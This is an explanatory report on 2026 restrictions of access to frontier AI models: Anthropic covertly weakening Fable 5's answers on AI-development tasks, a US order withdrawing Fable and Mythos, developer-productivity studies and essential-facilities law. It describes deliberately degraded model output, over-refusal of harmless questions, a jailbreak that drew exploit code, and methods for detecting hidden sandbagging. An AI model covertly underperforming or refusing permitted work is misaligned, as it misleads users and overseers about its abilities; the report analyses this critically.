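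The same terms cover competing products, and Anthropic's product range keeps growing. mkotlikov writes in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that Harvey and Legora, which sell legal software built on Claude, now compete with the legal features of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general work assistant. A lab that competes with its customers can have a motive to serve them badly, and the fear is that Anthropic could one day secretly weaken Claude for customers like these. The June limit covered only frontier model development, and there is no sign that Anthropic extended it to other products.

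The restriction still applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The restriction covers a "narrow set" of tasks, and the examples now include kernels (the low-level routines that run on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 5 takes over and the user sees a notice. API customers get a refusal labeled "frontier_llm" unless they have set up a fallback model.

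Those customers also pay for refusals in this category, even if Fable has produced no output, and then pay separately for the fallback model's answer. Anthropic says that charging discourages organized attempts to get around its safeguards, and that this category is among those with the fewest false alarms. That may well be true, but a researcher whom the filter flags by mistake is still charged for the refusal.

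Access has widened faster for biology than for AI research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% in August. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, biomedical research organizations could apply for Mythos, as security firms could. Neither program is for AI research. Lambert had asked for one in June, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, arguing that academics and non-profit researchers should get access without the safeguards once Anthropic knows who they are.

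### Why a hidden limit is worse than a refusal

A customer who gets a refusal can appeal, reword the request or take it to another lab. After the reversal, Lambert could at least test whether Fable was restricting his work. He wrote that the hidden manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have.

When a limit is hidden, customers don't know there is anything to appeal. As mkotlikov points out, a weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad answer, so customers blame their own instructions or data first. They also paid the full price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

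The damage can spread to people who never used Fable. Suppose a research group has a new idea for training a model across many machines and asks Fable to write the code. The code runs slowly, so the group concludes that the idea doesn't work and publishes that finding. Other groups then drop the idea. Neither the group nor its reviewers could discover that Fable's hidden limits had weakened the code.

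Tests of the model itself have the same problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's safeguards, scored 88%. Anthropic could explain the gap because it knew that 20.9% of Fable's attempts had triggered a visible safeguard and finished on Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable on AI development during the hidden limit would have seen a low score but not its cause.

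Hidden weakening could also make real faults harder to notice. In the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. If a lab sometimes deliberately weakens its model's answers on certain topics, a developer who notices unusually poor work on those topics could attribute it to that policy and not report it.

Fable's hidden limit depended on how a filter classified each request, so two people could use the same model on the same day and reach different conclusions about what it could do. Thezvi notes that every lab's training also discourages some kinds of output, often without anyone knowing exactly which. But training produces one model for everybody, so researchers can measure its weaknesses and publish them.

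### How an outsider might detect one

Visible safeguards are fairly easy to test, because a tester can count the refusals. seconds0 gave Fable 120 harmless questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, which showed that Fable's safeguards caused the refusals.

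Hidden weakening produces no refusals, so a tester has to grade the answers. The tester could write pairs of about equally hard tasks, one on training a language model and the other on running a weather simulation, both across many machines. Fable and a second model, such as Opus 4.8, would each attempt both tasks. If Fable clearly beat the second model on the weather tasks but not on the training tasks, that would suggest something was limiting it on the training tasks. The tester would need many pairs and several attempts at each, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

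The number of graded answers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the limit and p₂ the success rate with it. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the limit cut success from 80% to 50%, the tester would need 7.84 × 0.41 ÷ 0.09, or about 36 answers in each group. A drop from 80% to 70% would require about 290 in each group. The comparison with a second model has four groups instead of two, which roughly doubles these numbers. A small team could run the test in a few days.

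Someone who tests ordinary requests without knowing where to look is very unlikely to detect the limit. With 0.03% of requests affected, a random sample needs about 10,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one weakened answer. The limit would lower the overall success rate only from 80% to 79.991%, and detecting that drop would take about 300 million answers in each group. Besanson's proposed audit, which compares a lab's own app with its API, would probably miss the limit too, since nothing suggests that Anthropic exempted its own app.

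Outside testing works only if the tester can guess the topic. Anthropic had named the topic in the system card, which counts in its favor, because the limit might otherwise have gone unnoticed for months. An AI developer that received a large share of weakened answers would have had the best chance of noticing, but even with a careful test it is hard to tell whether answers were deliberately weakened or the model is just bad at the subject. The best comparison would be with Mythos 5, but only approved organizations could use it.

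Outsiders also could not check the 0.03% estimate. mkotlikov observes that it describes how often the safeguard would act, not how often it would act on the wrong person.

### Safety, competition and Anthropic's own research

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Because the contract already banned competing models, the limit mainly mattered for people who would ignore the contract. After the backlash, the company added a national-security reason, saying it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

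Some of the evidence fits these reasons. The limit targeted the expensive infrastructure behind frontier models, not AI products in general. A filter on chip kernels also makes more sense as a security measure than as a way to win customers, and a contract is nearly useless against a foreign lab that uses false accounts.

Other evidence better fits a competitive motive. In its developer guide, Anthropic explains the "frontier_llm" category entirely by its commercial terms and doesn't mention safety. The limit also has no exemption for labs or universities with strong safeguards, though it should if the worry is recklessness. Security companies can apply for such an exemption for hacking tools.

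Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its own engineers at AI research, which somewhat weakens the safety case too. Thezvi sees a tension between that finding and the worry about helping rivals, though a model that can't replace an engineer may still save engineers a lot of time.

Howard's objection is the hardest to answer. If the danger is that AI development as a whole moves too fast, the lab with the best model should worry most about its own use of it, and Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. Howard proposed that the leading lab give everyone else access to its top model but agree not to use it for frontier research itself, so that by definition the frontier wouldn't advance.

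That doesn't quite follow. A rival could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would move the frontier. The leader's researchers could also keep working with older models. And the proposal would speed up the developers Anthropic considers reckless.

But the objection does show that limiting other developers makes the world safer only if Anthropic is more careful than they are. That may be true of some of them, but Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge. Thezvi thinks both motives were at work and that either is legitimate, since a company may refuse to help its competitors. That seems right about refusing, but it doesn't justify charging competitors for help while secretly making it worse.

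An access program for outside AI researchers would help show Anthropic's motives for the restriction. Anthropic could check who the applicants are and what they plan to build, much as it does in cybersecurity. If it approved academics but refused equally careful rivals, the restriction would look mostly commercial.

Anthropic decided to hide the limit and later to reveal it, and no outside body could have required either decision. Other models were available throughout, but customers who didn't know an answer was weaker had no reason to switch.

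| Limit | Who decided | Stated reason | Notice | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit, 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards | General disclosure in the system card; none with individual answers | Opus 4.8 or other labs' models, for customers who knew to switch |
| Open limit, announced 10 June 2026 and still in force | Anthropic | The same, plus national security and the ban on competing models | A notice or a reason with each flagged request | An Opus model, automatically in apps and by choice in the API; other labs' models |

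## The June 2026 order that withdrew two models for 19 days

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version for approved organizations. Two days earlier, Anthropic had apologized for hiding a limit inside Fable 5. Customers had used the models for three days and lost access for 19. In most of the earlier disputes, a lab turned away a customer, but this time the Commerce Department blocked sales that both Anthropic and its customers wanted.

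### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Export rules treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident as foreign, so the ban covered a German engineer on a work visa in Texas as well as one in Berlin.

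The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A lab may know a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these proves citizenship, and one business account can serve hundreds of employees. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models kept working.

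Customers who bought Claude through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on export controls and national AI capability, University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) attribute this to the legal duty falling on the model's maker.

### The disputed jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should stop. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials had reason to take its report seriously. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

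David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It called the flaws minor and already known.

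Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the exploit succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, and its statement on 12 June hadn't mentioned the exploit code. But anyone who has Amazon's report can easily repeat the comparison, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If older and weaker models could do as much, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers.

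The government's best argument is that a jailbreak unlocking something harmless may be a step towards one that unlocks Mythos's full hacking ability. Anthropic replies that it blocks many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only the harmless ones. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own experts didn't share the alarm that led to the order.

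Officials may have had another reason for the order. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. A ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to that fear than to a jailbreak, which a criminal in the United States could use just as easily.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations and exempted the company's foreign employees from the order. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in routine coding. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and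 report malicious activity. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

### Does using a model count as an export?

The Commerce Department based the order on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. These "is informed" letters take effect without public notice or comment. The bureau had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the June order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

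Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal case. The government needed to establish three things:

1. **The models are controlled technology.** The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
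2. **Giving technology to a foreigner is an export.** The regulations do say this, even when the foreigner is in the United States. Lawyers call it a deemed export to the person's home country.
3. **Answering a foreigner's prompt gives them the technology.** Much of the legal doubt concerns this step.

A Fable user sends text and gets text back, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Its rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, although a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something close to the source code. The government could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, but this too is slow and incomplete.

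Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of Fable's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review objects that the department's letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

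The government's case was therefore strongest for the few foreign employees who handled Fable's weights and weakest for the customers who lost the model. But a doubtful order can take effect before a court rules on it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

### Review before release

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Labs may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to anyone else, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get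 it early. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would take part.

The government used its influence again two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

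The rules for such reviews are secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which describes the framework that the White House showed to selected companies in early August. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day government review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Companies that weren't invited to the White House meetings didn't know what was in the framework.

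The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued to get the text. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

Critics on the left and right both describe this system as compulsory in practice. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, no lab can treat a White House request as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as an involuntary approval system. Neither paper claims that the government should be powerless, and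 Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures.

The critics seem right that labs will find it hard to refuse, since Anthropic's case had just shown them what might happen if they did. The delay to GPT-5.6 was short, though, and a lab with a dangerous model might reasonably want a second opinion. The secrecy is harder to defend. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did without a published framework or list of partners.

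### Anthropic's own rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic had already chosen to exclude some foreign customers. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a software firm in Singapore, where Claude is available, can't use it if a Chinese parent owns 60% of the firm.

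Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force Chinese-owned companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models. These are real risks, and Anthropic has accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of copying Claude's abilities by querying it on a large scale. But the rule depends only on who owns a company, not on what it does, so it treats a games studio like a defense contractor. The studio could regain access only by changing its owners, however well it behaved.

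The ownership rule was much easier to apply than the government's order. Companies keep records of their shareholders, and Anthropic can ask for them before it signs a contract. A ban on individual foreigners would require Anthropic to know the citizenship of every Claude user. The ownership rule also lets a company check in advance whether it is affected, which no customer could have done on the morning of 12 June.

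### An experiment on 297 programmers

The withdrawal gave researchers an unusual chance to measure what people lose when the best model becomes unavailable. The same users had Fable, lost it and got it back, on dates they did not choose. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Programmers there propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and someone merges the request to add the change.

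Claude Code can label each change with the name of the model that helped write it. Hua compared 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable in the model's first three days with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 that summer and never named Fable.

| Period in 2026 | Share of the 297 developers' pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days after launch | 82.3% |
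| Suspension | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July, after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the group's pull requests named Opus 4.8. Hua then asked whether developers got fewer changes merged without Fable, using a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how one group's results changed with how another group's results changed over the same days, so that anything affecting both groups drops out. The equation is

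Y = α + γ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + ε

Y is 1 if a pull request was merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. The term α accounts for lasting differences between developers, and γ for differences between days, such as weekends. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable group's pull requests before the launch, during the first three days and after the model's return. The suspension is the baseline, so β₁ and β₃ each compare a period with Fable to the period without it. The term ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

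Hua's main estimate, the average of β₁ and β₃, is that access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The data are therefore consistent with a small benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

Developers didn't use Fable for everything even when they could. Its share of pull requests averaged about 54 points higher in the two periods with access than during the suspension. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives a benefit of about 2.6 points for a pull request that used Fable. Hua estimates 2.7 points, again with an interval that includes zero.

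The developers didn't slow down either, each opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after its return. Hua also looked at 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model in one of five upgrades. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although the newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Fable scored 80.0% on that test, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

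### What the experiment can't measure

Hua suggests developers mostly give coding agents work the older model can already do. This is plausible, but merging is a crude measure of success. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the group had 92.7% of its pull requests merged within seven days, so even a perfect model could have added only about seven points. A gain of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would have removed more than half of the failures. The study therefore can't rule out that Fable helped a good deal with the few jobs that would otherwise have failed.

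In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge shows that the author was satisfied, but not whether the code was good or how long the author spent fixing it.

Fable's weak return after 1 July is also hard to interpret. Most developers may not have missed it, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic included Fable in its subscriptions only until 7 July, for up to half of a user's weekly limit, and then charged extra. The new classifier also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. Either could have kept people on Opus 4.8 even if they thought Fable was better.

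The study's main limit as evidence about dependence is that these developers lost a model but kept their supplier. They moved to the same lab's next-best model, in the same tool, with the same account. They had also had Fable for only three days, too short a time to build a product around it. The study is good evidence that losing the best model does little harm to everyday programming. It doesn't show what would happen to a company that lost Claude altogether, or to one that, like the five-person security firm, worked on problems where the newest model is much better.

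Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 more closely resembled the loss of a supplier. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks after the national data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italian GitHub users with users elsewhere in Europe. Experienced developers' overall output didn't change, though they got slower at routine tasks. Less experienced developers briefly produced more without ChatGPT.

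*Beyond code* (Bonabi et al., 2025) used the same ban and found that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by about 6%, with novices gaining the most. The two studies disagree about beginners. Neither cleanly measures the effect of losing all access, because Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location. In early 2023 most programmers also used ChatGPT by copying snippets out of a chat window, while today's agents write and submit whole changes. Losing every model from a lab would probably disrupt a programmer's work more now than it did then, but nobody has measured how much.

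### What allied countries learned

The order made no exception for America's allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had spent weeks helping to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

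Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse with AI, because private companies own the models and answer to their shareholders as well as their home government.

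Copying the Galileo solution would be very expensive. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and a single cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can't hope to train frontier models. These countries could afford computers to run existing models for government and critical services, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They could also negotiate with Washington for guarantees such as published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

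Woodward and Rogoyski admit that the June order may prove a one-off, since Anthropic restored access within weeks and American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it. The request to OpenAI two weeks later supports this argument, although it delayed a launch and existing users kept their access. They also say that the danger to national security is mostly in the future, because attackers still get in mainly through basic failures such as unpatched software. For a ministry that has neglected its updates, installing them is more urgent than access to Fable.

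CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, believes that European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" suppliers, including Chinese ones. But Chinese suppliers are also subject to government control. Compliance Week notes that Beijing has had its own AI controls since 2023 and could easily extend them.

### How customers can protect themselves

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organizations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight model as a further fallback. The advice is for governments and operators of critical services, but the security firm could follow much of it.

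The easiest step is routing software, which sits between the firm's tool and the labs. The firm lists its models in order of preference, and if the first returns an error, the router sends the same request to the second. This would have worked well on 12 June if the second model was still available. A firm that listed Fable from Anthropic and then Fable from Amazon would have lost both. Listing Fable and then Opus 4.8 would have kept the tool running, but wouldn't help a firm that Anthropic banned. A router also reacts only to errors, so it wouldn't detect a drop in answer quality like the one Fable's hidden limit would have caused.

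A second American lab is good protection against a decision by the first lab, but weaker against one by the government. In the last days of June, Fable was unavailable and GPT-5.6 was open only to approved partners. The firm could still have used Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so an older model would have been a better fallback than a rival's newest one.

Contracts offer limited protection. Cursor's contract with OpenAI guaranteed it notice, but no contract could have made Anthropic keep serving foreign customers after a government order that took effect immediately. Customers can ask for a refund for lost service, prompt notice of any order and help moving to another model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users. Nationality records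 might let a company's American staff regain access sooner after a similar order, if the lab agreed to rely on them. But the company would have to treat its foreign staff differently and hold more personal data.

The most useful precaution is probably to test the fallback before it is needed. The security firm could collect 200 pieces of code with known flaws and run them through its main model and its fallback every month. If each piece takes 20,000 tokens to read and 2,000 to answer, a run on a model at Fable's prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens costs $60, with $40 for input and $20 for output. The firm would learn how many flaws the fallback misses and whether its instructions need rewriting. It can also get its large customers to approve the fallback in advance.

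None of this gives customers any influence over the decision. Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department, while its customers could only wait, switch models or go to court. As the controls were lifted, Anthropic offered early access to future models and computing power for government research.

| Restriction | Who decided | Stated reason | Notice | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Commerce Department for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone because it couldn't check nationality | National security; no details in the letter | None | Opus 4.8 and other labs' models |
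| GPT-5.6, limited release from 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security of a model with "Mythos-like" ability | One day, through press reports | GPT-5.5 and other labs' models |
| Chinese-owned companies, from September 2025 | Anthropic | Chinese legal control over the owners; military use; copying of Claude | A public rule that companies can check against their own ownership | Other labs' models where their rules allow; open-weight models |

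## Essential-facilities law: making a dominant lab supply its rivals

Customers who lost Fable to a government order could blame only the government, but a customer cut off by a lab it competes with can try competition law (antitrust, in American usage). Companies are normally free to choose whom they supply, but essential-facilities law makes an exception when a dominant company controls something its competitors can't do without.

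The exception is narrow in the United States and somewhat wider in the European Union. Windsurf would probably have lost in both, but for different reasons.

### The American cases

The American essential-facilities doctrine goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railroads jointly owned the Association, which controlled both rail bridges and the ferry across the Mississippi at St. Louis, so no railroad could pass through the city without using them. The Supreme Court allowed the shared system to continue but ordered the owners to let other railroads join on fair terms. The owners also had to give railroads that stayed outside access on terms as close as possible to their own.

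The Court didn't use the phrase "essential facility". Lower courts developed the doctrine later, and the version they cite most comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago. MCI sold long-distance calls in competition with AT&T, but it needed AT&T's local networks to reach people's telephones, and AT&T refused some of the connections. The court required proof of four things:

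1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. Providing the facility is feasible.

MCI won on the local connections, although the court ordered a new trial on damages.

Two years later the Supreme Court reached a similar result without relying on the doctrine. In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The rival's market share roughly halved, and the Court upheld a jury verdict in the rival's favor.

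*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made essential-facilities claims much harder to win. A New York law firm that bought local phone service from AT&T sued Verizon for mishandling rival phone companies' orders. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and warned that forced sharing can discourage investment by both the owner and its rivals, makes judges set prices and terms, and brings competitors together in negotiations that could turn into collusion.

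The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability. The ski company had ended a voluntary arrangement that was presumably profitable, which suggested that it was willing to give up profit to hurt a rival. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily. The Court also said that it had never recognized the essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognize or reject it in this case. Lower courts can therefore still apply the *MCI* test, but plaintiffs rarely win.

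In a more recent case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of refusing API access to competing apps. In June 2021, Judge James Boasberg ruled that a general policy of refusing rivals was lawful. Cutting off an app that already had access might be unlawful, but Facebook had last done so in 2013, too long ago for the injunction the FTC wanted. The distinction helps Windsurf, because Anthropic had been supplying it.

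### Windsurf under the four-part test

Windsurf would have lost an essential-facilities claim against Anthropic on monopoly control. In a 1945 ruling against the aluminum maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough. By Menlo Ventures' figures, Anthropic had 32% of business API usage in mid-2025.

Windsurf's lawyers could have argued for a narrower market, such as models good enough to run a coding agent. Anthropic's share of that market would have been higher, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close behind in the coding apps on OpenRouter, and the lead changed repeatedly. Windsurf would have needed evidence that customers wouldn't accept a substitute, and it probably had the best available, because its free users lost direct access to Claude for about six weeks. If a large share of them left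 for Cursor while Windsurf was offering them discounted Gemini, Claude was hard to replace, but if few left, the case would fail.

Windsurf would also have struggled to show that it couldn't duplicate Claude. A startup couldn't train a frontier model, but a court would also consider what Windsurf could buy. It could buy Gemini and some Claude capacity from other hosts, which was enough to keep its paying users supplied. The result might have been different if Anthropic had also told the other hosts to stop supplying Windsurf, or if no other model could do the job.

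Denial of access is easier to prove. Anthropic, whose Claude Code competed with Windsurf, cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity on less than a week's notice. Anthropic would have replied that Windsurf's users could still use their own Anthropic API keys, but a company doesn't have useful access if each new customer has to open an account with its rival.

Anthropic could feasibly supply Windsurf, since it had already been doing so and went on serving Cursor and Devin. A real shortage of computing power would make it less feasible to serve everyone, but it wouldn't explain why Windsurf lost nearly all of its supply.

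Windsurf's situation fits *Aspen* better than *MCI*. Anthropic ended a voluntary arrangement, sold the same product to the public at list prices, and turned down a customer that said it was willing to pay. But *Aspen* also requires monopoly power, and since *Trinko* courts have looked for evidence that a company gave up profit for no sensible reason except to harm competition. Anthropic was short of capacity and could probably sell what it withdrew from Windsurf to other customers, so it may have given up no profit. It also had a plausible reason not to supply a company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Internal messages showing idle capacity, or a plan to move Windsurf's users to Claude Code, would have undercut these explanations.

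### The European test and the charging app

European law begins from Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The classic case on refusing access is *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to pay Mediaprint, which published the country's biggest papers, to deliver it through the only nationwide home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said that a refusal would be abusive only under three conditions:

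- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
- The refusal has no objective justification.
- The service is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could distribute its newspaper by post and through shops and kiosks. It wasn't enough that a small paper couldn't afford its own home-delivery network. Bronner would have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's. On that reasoning, Windsurf would have to show that even a company as big as Anthropic couldn't profitably build a rival to Claude, although Google and OpenAI had already built competing models.

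The court relaxed this test in February 2025 in *Android Auto* (case C-233/23). Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, had an app for finding and booking electric-car charging points. In 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, citing security and the work of writing a template for this type of app. The Italian competition authority fined Google about €100 million, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice how the law applied.

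The Court of Justice held that the app's maker didn't have to prove that access to Android Auto was indispensable, because Google hadn't built the platform solely for its own use. If a dominant company develops a platform that other companies' apps can use, refusing an app access can be abusive even when the app could survive without it. It's enough that the platform would make the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could exclude, hinder or delay a competing product.

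Google could still justify a refusal if access would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use, or if it was technically impossible. The lack of a template did not justify refusing, and Google would have to write one within a reasonable time, though it could charge a fair price for it.

### Meta shuts rival chatbots out of WhatsApp

In the nearest live example, AI companies want access to an app's users rather than to a model. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms of the interface businesses use to exchange messages with WhatsApp users. The new terms barred AI providers if AI was the main thing they offered, which Meta would decide "in its sole discretion". A restaurant could still use a chatbot to take orders. ChatGPT and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke had until 15 January 2026 to leave, after which Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, would be the only AI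 assistant on WhatsApp.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) acted first, ordering Meta on 22 December to suspend the new terms while it investigated. An authority can impose such an interim measure if a breach is apparent at first sight and waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition.

The authority treated WhatsApp as a platform open to others and applied *Android Auto*, partly because of Meta's past conduct. Meta had promoted conversations with AI on WhatsApp since 2022. Elcano, the Spanish company behind Luzia, said that it paid Meta about $5,000 a month at first and more than $1 million a little over a year later. Meta then made such messages free from November 2024. The competition-law blogger escadas had made the same argument weeks earlier in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, noting that Meta built the business interface for other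 companies to use.

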